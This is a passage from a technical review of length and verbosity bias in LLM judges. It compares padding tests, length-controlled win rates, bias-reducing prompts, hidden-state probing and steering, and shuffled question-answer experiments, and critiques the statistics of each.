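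GPT-4o was a judge in all three studies, which makes it the best place to compare them.

| | *Judging the Judges* | Norman and colleagues | *Auditing the Judge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50 pairs, one a rewrite of the other | 2,391 unedited MT-Bench pairs | Held-out pairs, edited for length |
| Measure | Longer picks minus shorter picks | Correlation of length gap with verdict | Share of verdicts that changed |
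| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 | 36.6% |

The share of changed verdicts doesn't measure whether a judge favours longer answers. Suppose researchers lengthen one answer in each of 100 pairs, and the judge switches to the longer answer in 18 pairs and away from it in another 18. It has changed 36% of its verdicts, but its net preference for length is zero. A figure of 36.6% is therefore compatible with a padding score of −0.04. The same figure would indicate a strong bias if nearly all the changes went towards the longer answer, but EconoTimes reports only the total.

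A change rate also needs a baseline, because judges change their verdicts for other reasons. The median judge in the study by Norman and colleagues changed 9% of its MT-Bench verdicts and 17% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4o's 36.6% is well above both, so the edits probably affected its verdicts. The proper comparison would be a rewrite that keeps the length the same. Other rewrites in *Auditing the Judge* also had large effects. EconoTimes reports that recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts. Across the judges tested, the average was 28.6% for lists, 15.4% for a professional tone and 7.9% for a narrative structure.

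The choice of cases may also affect the result. *Auditing the Judge* measures the strength of a bias on cases where the judge and people originally agreed. A changed verdict is then usually a new disagreement with people, which is more worrying than a change on a pair with no clear winner. But because the judge starts out agreeing with people on every case, any disturbance can only reduce agreement, whatever its cause.

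Norman and colleagues took pairs of unedited answers by different models and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. By the formula at the start of this section, this correlation combines the bias with any difference in quality that accompanies length, so a low correlation would be weak evidence against bias even with perfect data.

The correlations are also surprisingly low. When there are no ties and the length gap is about the same in every pair, the correlation equals the padding score, so the two measures are on roughly the same scale. A correlation of 0.01 corresponds to picking the longer answer 50.5% of the time. The 21 judges included all five from the padding test, whose correlations ranged from 0.0009 to 0.0035. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a padding score of 0.40 but a correlation of only 0.0025. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest padding score of the five and the highest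 correlation.

These correlations are probably smaller than even a perfectly fair judge would produce. The MT-Bench answers come from models of very different strength, and the better models tended to give fuller answers, so a fair judge would show some positive correlation with length. The estimates also vary less than chance would predict. With 2,391 pairs, a true correlation of zero has a standard error of about 0.02, but the largest of the 21 values is 0.0103. This could still happen by chance, because the judges marked the same pairs and often agreed, so their errors would tend to move together. Alternatively, the two presentation orders may have partly cancelled out, as they would if the calculation reversed the verdicts for the swapped order but not the length differences. This is a guess, but it would be safer to recompute the 0.011 figure from the individual verdicts before relying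 on it.

Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from the kinds of pairs they used, not from statistical noise. A judge's slight preference for longer answers changes few verdicts in unedited pairs, where one answer is often clearly better, but it can decide the winner in padded pairs, where the content is nearly the same. Verbosity bias is therefore more likely to affect a ranking of two closely matched models than a ranking of a strong model and a weak one.

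Prompts differ as well. *Judging the Judges* used a minimal prompt and allowed ties. Norman and colleagues used a single template and turned off the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They caution that other prompts, or the same models with reasoning on, could give different results. But model generation can't explain the gap, because the same five judges appear on both sides of it.

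On present evidence, the padding test deserves the most weight. Although it is small and has some faulty pairs, it comes closest to the definition of verbosity bias. It suggests that the bias was substantial in some 2025 judges and slight or absent in others. Its main weakness, the small sample, would be easy to fix, because measuring a padding score to within 0.05 takes about 1,500 pairs, fewer than Norman and colleagues had each judge mark on MT-Bench alone.

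### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer an account of why length helps an answer win. They split the win rate into two components. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. In a simplified form, with D for desirability, M for information mass and σ for the logistic function,

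$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left[(D_a - D_b) + (M_a - M_b)\right]$$

Length doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the result only by changing M, which is what Hu and colleagues concluded from their experiments.

The account predicts that a complete answer should beat a version cut to 40% of its length, because cutting lowers M, and the complete answer nearly always won. It also predicts that a padded answer should win no more often than the original, because padding leaves M about where it was. Results from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o fit this second prediction, but Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to have given some credit for length itself, or for formatting or fluency that came with it.

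Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the words of an answer are, given the question. Rephrased material is easier to predict than new material but rarely completely predictable, so even padding adds a little entropy. The measure also doesn't separate useful information from irrelevant information. An answer about fever that digresses into the history of the thermometer gains information mass, but a judge that rewards the digression still has a verbosity bias.

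As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length. They prepared reference answers in several length bands, and the judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. A 500-word answer, for example, has to beat a reference of about 500 words. This shows which model uses its words better, but it doesn't reward a model for fitting the length of its answer to the question.

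### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction for length bias is the statistical one in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval ranks models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Its raw win rates were easy to inflate. When GPT-4 Turbo was prompted to give concise or verbose answers, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

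To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, it reads

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{L_m - L_b}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The middle term is the effect of length, where L is the length of each answer and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the fifth hundred. The last term accounts for prompt difficulty, where γ describes the prompt and ψ describes how much the model gains or loses on prompts of that kind. After fitting, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

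This example uses invented numbers and omits the prompt term. Suppose a model's answers match the baseline's length on half the prompts and are 200 words longer on the other half, so the standard deviation s of the length difference is 100 words. Let θ be 0.2 and φ be 0.8.

| Prompts | Length term | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0 | σ(0.20) = 55% |
| 200 words longer | 0.8 × tanh(2) = 0.77 | σ(0.97) = 73% |
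| All, raw | | 64% |
| All, length-controlled | 0 | 55% |

The model wins 64% of its comparisons, and the correction takes away the nine points that come with the longer answers.

In the experiment with concise and verbose answers, the correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the corrected ranking is closer to public preferences, but weaker evidence about quality, since the voters may also prefer longer answers.

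The correction removes real quality differences when longer answers win because their extra content makes them better. Suppose that, in the same table, the longer answers came on prompts with two questions and the baseline answered only one. The model's 73% would then reflect better answers, and the raw figure of 64% would be right. The regression would still return 55%, because the verdicts and lengths are unchanged. The prompt term helps only to the extent that two-question prompts also shift other models' results.

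Longer answers may often score higher because they are better. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues added human quality scores to their regression, the link between length and judges' scores nearly disappeared. A length correction applied to that data would have removed mostly credit that people thought the answers deserved. Where human scores or an answer key exist, controlling for quality directly and checking whether length still matters is better than correcting for length. A length correction makes more sense for casual chat, where models can easily pad their answers and nobody has checked the content, than for medical answers, where an extra sentence may be advice to go to hospital.

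The regression can also miss a length bias. If a model's answers are about 200 words longer than the baseline's on every prompt, the length difference barely varies, so its effect is hard to estimate. The bonus for length can then be counted as skill in θ.

*Auditing the Judge* proposes a correction that should be less prone to the first of these errors. It estimates the strength of each bias from controlled edits, then subtracts the estimated effects from the judge's decision, without retraining the judge. Because the estimates come from edits, the correction doesn't rely on the assumption that the longer of two natural answers was no better. The gain is modest so far. EconoTimes reports that the correction repaired about 31.8% of the preference changes that the biases had caused.

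### Prompts meant to reduce bias

Changing the prompt is cheaper than fitting a regression, and *Judging the Judges* tested several ways of doing it. One prompt required the judge to reason step by step before its verdict. A combined version added scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, ran every comparison in both orders, and called a tie if the verdicts differed. These are the padding scores under each:

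| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Of the ten scores under the new prompts, eight are higher than under the minimal prompt, one is the same, and one, Gemini 2.5 Pro's under the combined prompt, is lower. The average rises from 0.18 to 0.30 and 0.33 under the new prompts. Most of the individual changes are within the margin of error, but the table shows no evidence that either new prompt reduces verbosity bias, and GPT-4o seems to have acquired a verbosity bias. Running the minimal prompt in both orders, without the other changes, moved no score by more than 0.16.

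The combined prompt's criteria may have contributed to the problem, because a padded answer can look more complete and more deeply reasoned. But the step-by-step prompt had no such criteria, so they can't be the whole explanation. For Claude, a drop in ties may also have contributed. On MT-Bench, it called a tie in 24% of pairs under the minimal prompt and 4% when it reasoned step by step. If its ties also fell on the padded pairs, Claude more often had to choose between answers with the same content, and length was one of the few differences between them. But GPT-4o's ties became more frequent on MT-Bench, so its change needs another explanation.

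The same prompts often improved agreement with people. Under the combined prompt, Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 63.5% to 71.0%. But both also favoured longer answers more in the padding test. A team that chose its prompt by human agreement alone would have adopted the combined one and missed this side effect.

The gains in agreement didn't carry over reliably either. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, the combined prompt lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 65.3%. Calling a tie whenever the two orders disagree is sensible when ties are possible, but every tie on LLMBar is an error. Step-by-step reasoning worked better on LLMBar, raising Claude's agreement from 74.0% to 87.0%.

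None of these general-purpose prompts centred on length. The prompt in the Rwandan clinical study included an explicit instruction to ignore length, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 still rated longer answers much higher. The study didn't edit the answers, so the longer ones may have deserved some of that credit. Running the padding test with and without the instruction would show whether the instruction helps.

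## Probing and steering the judge's hidden states

A padding experiment can show that extra words raise a judge's score, but not why. Length itself might raise the score, or padding might raise it by making the answer seem more thorough. Researchers who have the model's weights, the numbers that define it, can examine the calculations that turn the text into a score. They can also alter those calculations partway through and see whether the score changes.

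### How probes and steering work

An LLM reads text as tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. The model computes the next token from the state of the last one, so for a judge about to write a score, the end of the prompt is a natural place to look. A typical experiment has four steps:

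1. Run the judge on two sets of answers that differ in one property, such as short answers and padded versions of them. Save the hidden state at the same token position and layer each time.
2. Train a linear probe on these states. It learns a weight for each number and a threshold, and classifies an answer as padded if the weighted sum is above the threshold. Then test it on answers that it did not see in training.
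3. Average the states in each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, that leads from "short" to "padded".
4. Run the judge on a new answer, add a multiple of v to its hidden state, let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and read off the score.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$v = \bar h_{padded} - \bar h_{short}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the state towards "short".

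In an invented example, a hidden state has only two numbers. The first tracks the length of the answer, and the second tracks how complete the answer seems. The judge's score is 4 plus the second number.

| Answer | Short version | Score | Padded version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 6 | (4, 3) | 7 |
| B | (2, 3) | 7 | (5, 4) | 8 |
| C | (3, 1) | 5 | (6, 2) | 6 |

The average state is (2, 2) for the short versions and (5, 3) for the padded ones, so the difference v is (3, 1). Adding v to the short version of answer B changes its state from (2, 3) to (5, 4) and raises its score from 7 to 8, just as padding does. Adding 2v (α = 2) changes the state to (8, 5) and raises the score to 9, higher than with padding.

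A probe could classify all six versions correctly by checking whether the first number is above 3.5, even though that number has no effect on the score. A successful probe therefore shows only that a simple rule can extract the information, which the judge may never use.

Steering is stronger evidence than probing because it changes the score, but it can also mislead. Length makes up most of v, yet only the smaller second component affects the score. A researcher who called v "the length direction" and saw the score rise would wrongly conclude that this judge rewards length.

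### Length and six other surface cues

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed study of this kind, *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, covering subjects from school mathematics to medical research, and collected one answer to each question from a pool of six models. They then edited every answer in seven ways, each with a version meant to raise the score and a version meant to lower it. The edits changed the answer's length, tone or citations, or added a claim about its source, its author's social identity, how carefully someone had revised it or what earlier reviewers thought of it.

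Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers recorded hidden states in three of them (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B) and reported steering results for Llama.

The length edits were mild. For the longer version, an LLM added a few explanatory or transitional phrases, whereas the padding test in *Judging the Judges* nearly tripled the length. Llama's average score rose from 5.84 to 6.00 for the longer versions and fell to 5.24 for the shorter ones, so shortening an answer changed the score almost four times as much as lengthening it did. The gain from lengthening ranged from 0.04 points on school mathematics to 0.32 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

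Human raters saw little difference in overall quality between the two versions in 250 pairs with edited length. Their average rating was 2.94, where 3 means equally good. This supports treating the score changes as bias. However, the judge prompts printed in the paper contain the answer but not the question, although the method section describes a prompt with both. If the judges saw only the answers, a shorter version gave them less information, so some of the penalty may have been reasonable.

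#### How the researchers found the directions

To find a direction for each cue, Xu and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the edit shifted the score at least two points the expected way. They computed the direction in six ways. Three of these summarise the change in hidden state from the original answer to the edited one, for example by averaging. The other three find the boundary that best separates the original answers' states from those of the edited answers that moved furthest away.

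Methods of the same type gave nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.91, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Between the two types, the cosines were 0.55 to 0.65, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions but low enough to make the term "the bias direction" imprecise. The researchers describe the bias as occupying three to five dimensions for each cue they analysed this way.

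Choosing pairs by their change in score makes the signal clearer, but it also gives the direction more of whatever moves the score, whether or not that is related to length. In the two-number example, suppose padding always adds 3 to the first number and adds either 0 or 2 to the second, equally often. The average difference is (3, 1) across all pairs, but (3, 2) among the pairs whose score rose by two points. Steering with the direction from the selected pairs is therefore more likely to work.

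#### Steering and its controls

For each cue, the researchers searched for the value of α that moved the scores most. At least 93% of the outputs had to remain valid scores, and the ranking of the answers could change no more than it did under a comparable edit to the text.

They steered verbosity only with the direction from shortened answers, and only to lower scores. Their strongest setting moved scores by 1.46 points, compared with 0.61 for shortening the answers themselves. They measured these shifts as the Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores, which equals the average drop when every score falls. Random directions of the same strength moved scores by 0.19 points on average, and by 0.32 at most in five draws.

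The 1.46 shift doesn't measure the size of the verbosity bias, because the researchers chose α to maximize the shift. The push was more than twice the effect of the edit itself, so it probably put the judge into states that shortening an answer never produces. It also acted at the last layer, where little calculation remains and a push can change the choice of number almost directly. A more informative result comes from layer 18, where a much weaker push along a direction from one of the boundary methods still moved scores by 1.12 points.

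The random-direction control is necessary but easy to pass. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so a random push barely changes anything the judge uses to choose a score. The control can rule out that any push of that strength would disrupt the judge, but it can't distinguish a direction for length from one for poor quality in general.

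Xu and colleagues ran a stricter control on four of the other cues, steering each with the directions for the remaining three. These directions had 39% to 45% of the effect of the cue's own direction, and about three to four and a half times the effect of a random one. So the cues seem to share part of their direction, perhaps something like "this is a worse answer", while the rest is specific to each. The test left out verbosity, so it's unclear how much of the verbosity direction is about length.

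The evidence for steering in both directions also includes tests with other cues: negative reviews, missing citations and a note that nobody had checked the answer. Subtracting the direction while the judge read the edited answers removed 52% to 62% of the shift in scores, or 45% to 54% on answers the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. Asking an LLM to rewrite the answers in neutral terms removed only 9% to 15%.

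They ran no such test for verbosity and didn't steer with a direction from lengthened answers, so the verbosity result is about a penalty for brevity. The same bias may also reward padding, but the uneven score changes (0.60 points lost and 0.16 gained) are a reason not to assume so.

#### Predicting when the judge will fail

Xu and colleagues also used the hidden states to predict the judge's mistakes. They report the results as AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

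Probes of the judge's hidden states could tell original answers from those with an edit meant to lower the score, with an AUC of 0.97. They were less accurate at predicting whether the edit would lower the score by at least one point. On three benchmarks held out of training, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task. A more complex probe did better on the benchmarks used in training (0.90) but fell to 0.75 on the held-out ones. The gap between 0.97 and 0.82 illustrates the limit of probes, because many edits were clearly detectable in the hidden state but did not change the score.

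GPT-4o mini scored only about 0.63 when it predicted from the text of the answers which ones would lose points. But the comparison favours the hidden states, because the linear predictor was trained on thousands of this judge's own verdicts, while GPT-4o mini was given no examples. A text classifier trained on the same verdicts would be a fairer baseline.

The new benchmarks used the same types of edit as before. A note about unhappy reviewers lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points on average, while an emotional tone lowered it by 0.07. A predictor could therefore do well just by recognising the type of edit, so the 0.82 is good evidence that the method transfers to new questions, but not that it would detect an unfamiliar bias.

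### Steering against self-preference

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to steer a judge away from favoring its own text. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. A majority of three gold judges (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) decided which of Llama's votes were justified.

The researchers made steering vectors in two ways. In the first, they subtracted the average hidden state for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones. In the second, they adjusted a vector until it made GPT-3.5's summary the likelier choice. They tested each kind of vector without telling the judge who wrote each summary, and again with the summaries labelled as Llama's own or another model's. They also fine-tuned a copy of the judge on the gold verdicts. The table shows how often each method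 reversed the judge's original vote. A perfect correction would reverse 100% of the votes in the first column and none in the others.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
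| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vectors reversed nearly all of Llama's votes for itself, whether or not they were deserved, and left most of its votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a non-linear pattern. A simpler explanation is that the averaged vectors push the judge towards GPT-3.5's summary regardless of its quality. When the judge isn't told who wrote each summary, the vectors might do this through some feature of GPT-3.5's wording. Length is unlikely to be that feature, since the prompt limited every summary to 30 words.

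The optimised vector with hidden authors had a different problem. It reversed about half of the correct votes on both sides, so on those pairs the judge became no more reliable than a coin toss. Fine-tuning corrected fewer unjustified votes but did far less damage. A written warning about self-preference reversed no unjustified votes at all. (The paper's table also has the warning reversing every justified vote for itself, which is hard to reconcile with the zero. That row may give the share of votes kept.)

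Even the 97% may not be an improvement. Human raters agreed with the gold judges on 80.2% of all the verdicts they checked, but on only 43.8% of the votes labelled unjustified. If people preferred one summary or the other each time, they sided with Llama in the remaining 56.2%. Reversing 97% of these votes, without regard to which ones people agreed with, would lower Llama's agreement with people from about 56% to

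$$0.97 \times 43.8\% + 0.03 \times 56.2\% \approx 44\%.$$

The label "unjustified" also covers ordinary mistakes, a problem that several of the same researchers later tried to correct for in work with Roytburg. So the experiment shows that a vector can make a judge vote for its own text less often, but it doesn't isolate a bias that researchers could remove without harming the judge's good judgment.

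### Verbosity as a "causal driver"

*The Unreliable Judges* makes the strongest claim about length. The researchers probed an LLM evaluator's hidden states, applied targeted steering, and concluded that verbosity is "a major causal driver" of the LLMs' self-preference.

For length to drive a preference for AI-written answers, those answers have to be longer than the human ones, and length has to raise the score. If each extra 100 words adds d points, the contribution of length to the bias is

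$$B_{from\ length} = d \times \frac{L_{AI} - L_{human}}{100}$$

where L is the average number of words. With invented figures of 0.2 points per 100 words and AI answers that are 150 words longer, length contributes 0.3 points. That would be most of a total bias of 0.4 points, but only a small part of a bias of 2. Raising a judge's scores by steering along a verbosity direction bears only on d, and only if the direction really stands for length. Whether length is a *major* driver also depends on the difference in length and on the size of the whole bias.

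A more direct test is to steer the judge away from verbosity while it scores both kinds of answer and measure how much of the bias disappears. If B is the bias before steering and B' the bias after it, the share removed is 1 − B'/B. This share could be misleading, because strong steering may push all the scores towards one end of the scale and narrow every gap, including those that reflect real differences in quality. Checking whether the steered scores also move closer to the experts' scores, answer by answer, guards against this. The preprint's design suits this check because human experts took part.

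Xu and colleagues provide partial support. In a different experiment, they found a direction related to length that changes scores, but their judge mainly penalised short answers and they didn't measure self-preference. The preprint's shuffling experiment is separate evidence that its judges reward length, and doesn't depend on interpreting a hidden state.

### Separating the judgment from its format

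A steering vector can change a score without changing the judge's assessment of the answer, because the judge also has to turn that assessment into a number, and the number can fail to match the assessment. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar, yes or no.

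Feldhus and colleagues looked for the source of such inconsistencies in five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 lines, with 8 to 27 billion parameters apart from one Qwen model with 7 billion. The five tasks ranged from judging grammar to rating chat answers. To detect changes too small to alter the printed score, they used the expected rating

$$EV = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

where P(r) is the probability that the model gives to the rating r just before it answers. A judge that gives a probability of 0.6 to a 3 and 0.4 to a 4 has an expected rating of 3.4, although it will usually print 3.

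They ran each model on pairs of prompts that called for opposite ratings. For every connection between the model's components, they estimated how much the expected rating would change if that connection carried its signal from the other prompt. They then repeated the procedure with category labels, such as "Yes" and "No", instead of numbers. They call the components that mattered in both formats the Latent Evaluator. The others handled a particular output format. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 of the strongest connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating.

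Two further experiments tested whether the shared components do the judging. In the first, the researchers ablated the components by setting their outputs to zero. The models' ratings collapsed, while in four of the five models, accuracy on knowledge questions generally fell less than when the researchers removed the same number of random components. The components do more than judge, however, because removing them still cut the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, compared with about 20% after random removal.

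The second experiment, activation patching, copied the shared components' activity from a prompt that called for the top rating into one that called for a negative label. If the components carry the judgment, the verdict should turn positive. In the smaller Qwen model, it did at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. Other models were much less consistent. On the chat-answer task, which is closest to ordinary LLM judging, the verdict turned positive 41% of the time in the larger Qwen model and 5% of the time in the larger Gemma model.

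Feldhus and colleagues think these failures occur because the output stage rejects a pattern copied from a different format. They acknowledge that the copied pattern may instead have been specific to the rating format, but they argue against this using results from more targeted steering. The evidence for a separate judging stage is therefore strong for one model and suggestive for the others.

They didn't test length, but their approach suggests a way to check verbosity steering. Xu and colleagues asked only for scores from 1 to 10, and their verbosity effect was strongest at the last layer. If the same vector also made a judge more likely to answer "No" when asked whether an answer is good, it would probably be changing the judge's assessment. If it lowered only numerical scores, it might just be making low numbers more likely.

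### What would show that the judge uses the direction

Steering can show that changing a judge's hidden state is sufficient to move its score. Saying that verbosity works through that state is a claim about mediation, meaning that padding a response changes the state and this change raises the score. Xu and colleagues explicitly claim only sufficiency, and say that establishing the judge's natural pathway would take other methods.

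The most direct test of mediation is to undo part of what padding does. Let z be the part of the hidden state under suspicion. The judge reads the padded answer a<sup>+</sup>, but the researchers reset z to the value it had for the original answer a. The total effect of padding and the part carried by z are then

$$T = S(a^{+}, z^{+}) - S(a, z), \qquad M = S(a^{+}, z^{+}) - S(a^{+}, z)$$

where z<sup>+</sup> is the value that z takes when the judge reads the padded answer normally. If M is close to T, the effect depends on z. If M is near zero, the judge gets there by another route, however well the probe and the steering worked.

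In the two-number example, padding answer B changes its state from (2, 3) to (5, 4) and raises its score from 7 to 8. Resetting the first number, length, to 2 leaves the score at 8, while resetting the second, apparent completeness, to 3 returns it to 7. The entire effect therefore passes through apparent completeness. Neither the probe nor steering along v could reveal this.

Unlike most steering, this test has no steering strength α to tune, because the reset is exactly as large as the change that padding caused. The test needs to run on many pairs, including the majority whose scores barely change, to avoid cherry-picking cases that support the hypothesis.

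Researchers could also remove the direction and score the original, a padded version and a truncated version of each answer. If the direction represents verbosity, padding should no longer raise the score, but truncation should still lower it. If truncation also stops affecting the score, the direction carries information about completeness that the judge needs.

Showing that the direction encodes only length is harder. Researchers can find separate directions for completeness, formatting and confident tone, subtract their contributions from the verbosity direction, and see whether the remainder still changes scores. But the remainder could always reflect another property that they haven't thought of. Path patching, which changes the signal only along selected connections, could narrow the possibilities by showing whether the direction affects the judging components or only the output stage.

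A negative result from any of these tests also needs careful interpretation. Feldhus and colleagues found signs that larger models send a judgment through several equivalent routes, so blocking one might leave the score unchanged even if it normally carries part of the effect.

### Why closed models are out of reach

All of these experiments require reading and changing numbers inside the model while it runs. Outsiders can usually reach a closed model only through an API, which returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. So Xu and colleagues could measure how GPT-4.1's scores responded to their edits, but not how the model computed those scores from the edited text. Asking the model to explain itself is no substitute, as the experiment with "human" and "LLM" labels showed.

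Results from an open model can't simply replace the missing ones. After Xu and colleagues aligned the hidden states of their three open judges, the directions for the same cue had cosine similarities of only 0.47 to 0.62 between models. The judges also differed in sensitivity. Edits meant to lower scores reduced them by an average of 0.94 points with Qwen3-14B and 0.36 with GPT-4.1.

OpenAI and other developers could run these tests on their own models. Outside researchers could use larger open-weight models, but the work takes a lot of computation. To trace how Gemma 3 12B judges grammar, Feldhus and colleagues had to evaluate about 1.46 million candidate connections, and the computation required limited them to between 100 and 500 pairs of prompts per task.

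## Scoring shuffled question-response pairs

In a shuffling experiment, the judge scores each answer with its own question, then again with a question from another pair. If the score barely falls, the answer's fit to its question contributed little to the original score. Unlike probing and steering, the experiment requires only scores, so it also works on closed models.

### How the shuffle works

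Start with a list of questions q and their answers a. A permutation π reassigns the questions so that no answer keeps its own, which means that π(i) ≠ i for every answer i. The drop for one answer is

$$D_i = S(q_i,a_i) - S(q_{\pi(i)},a_i)$$

Researchers then average the drops for long and short answers separately and take the difference:

$$\Delta = \bar D_{short} - \bar D_{long}$$

A plain random shuffle leaves one answer with its own question on average, however long the list is. Putting the questions in random order and giving each answer the question after its own prevents this. If the dataset has several answers to each question, they all need to move to other questions, because swapping two answers to the same question changes nothing. Repeating the shuffle a few times limits the effect of any one lucky match.

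These invented scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, show how to read the result.

| Invented figures | Own question | Wrong question | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 8.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Short answers | 7.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The difference between the drops, Δ, is 4.0 points. Shuffling increases the long answers' lead over the short ones from 1.0 to 5.0 points, and a long answer to the wrong question scores higher (8.0) than a short answer to the right one (7.5).

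The two drops matter as well as their difference, Δ, because Δ can be zero for different reasons. It would be zero for a judge that never used the question, since both drops would be zero. It would also be zero for a judge that took four points off every irrelevant answer, even if that judge added a fixed bonus for length. A positive Δ suggests that length, or something that comes with it, softens the penalty for irrelevance.

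### The result for long and short answers

*The Unreliable Judges* found the same pattern as in the invented example. Long answers kept high scores after shuffling paired them with the wrong questions, but short answers did not. The paper concluded that LLM judges reward verbosity "largely independently of content alignment".

This is stronger evidence than the correlation between length and score, because longer answers may simply be better when they are paired with their own questions. After the shuffle, a long answer about asthma is hardly more useful to somebody with knee pain than a short one, so most of the legitimate reasons for a higher score are gone. In the invented example, the long answers' original lead of 1.0 points might have been fully justified, but their lead of 5.0 after the shuffle is hard to justify.

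Shuffling lowered the short answers' scores, which shows that it broke the match between question and answer and that the judge responded to the change. A judge that ignored the question would have scored the short answers as high as before. The result therefore doesn't support the general claim that these judges score independently of content. At most, their scoring comes close to content-independent for long answers.

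A limit at the top of the scale could produce a similar pattern. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), LLM judges often gave preferred answers more than 8 out of 10, and rejected answers only slightly less. Suppose a judge's bonus for length would raise a long answer to 12, but the scale stops at 10. A four-point penalty for irrelevance takes the answer from 12 to 8, but its recorded score drops only two points, from 10 to 8. A short answer that started at 7.5 loses the full four. This judge still overrates long answers by adding a fixed bonus, but it penalises irrelevance equally in long and short answers.

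### Other explanations and how to test them

Scores for shuffled pairs depend heavily on the judge's prompt. If the prompt specifies medical accuracy or clarity but not relevance, a long, clear and true answer arguably deserves a high score under any question. Short answers could still lose points, because their meaning often depends on the question. "No, take paracetamol instead" may be sensible advice about combining ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug, but it's bad advice about whether to finish a course of antibiotics. A longer answer would name both drugs and explain the risk, so it would stay true under any question. A judge that checked only for truth could therefore produce the preprint's pattern without rewarding length.

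To test this, researchers can add a relevance rubric that has the judge separately score how well the answer addresses the question. If long mismatched answers score highly even on that, the wording of the original prompt can't be the whole explanation. But judges may not judge relevance well. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had four LLMs compare passages for relevance and found that in nearly a third of cases they treated unacceptable passages as equal to the best ones, meaning that their preference changed when the passages swapped places. The judges were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

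Long answers may also fit more than one question. A 400-word answer on high blood pressure probably covers salt, exercise, drugs and home monitoring, so it partly answers a question about any of them, while a two-sentence answer about salt doesn't. If the questions are all from one field, long answers may deserve some of the score they keep after shuffling.

Shuffling within topics and then across topics would show how much this overlap matters. If long answers keep their scores only within a topic, overlap is a good explanation. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, a system that marks a skills test gave the lowest possible score to 3.7% of answers paired with their own questions, 13.2% of those paired with another question on the same competency, and 35.0% of those paired with a question on a different competency.

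That system clearly used the question, but the result isn't a direct check on the preprint. The researchers didn't compare long and short answers, and the average answer had only 54 words. The system also differs from an ordinary judge because GPT-5-series models pick out features of each answer, and a regression fitted to human ratings turns these into a score. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

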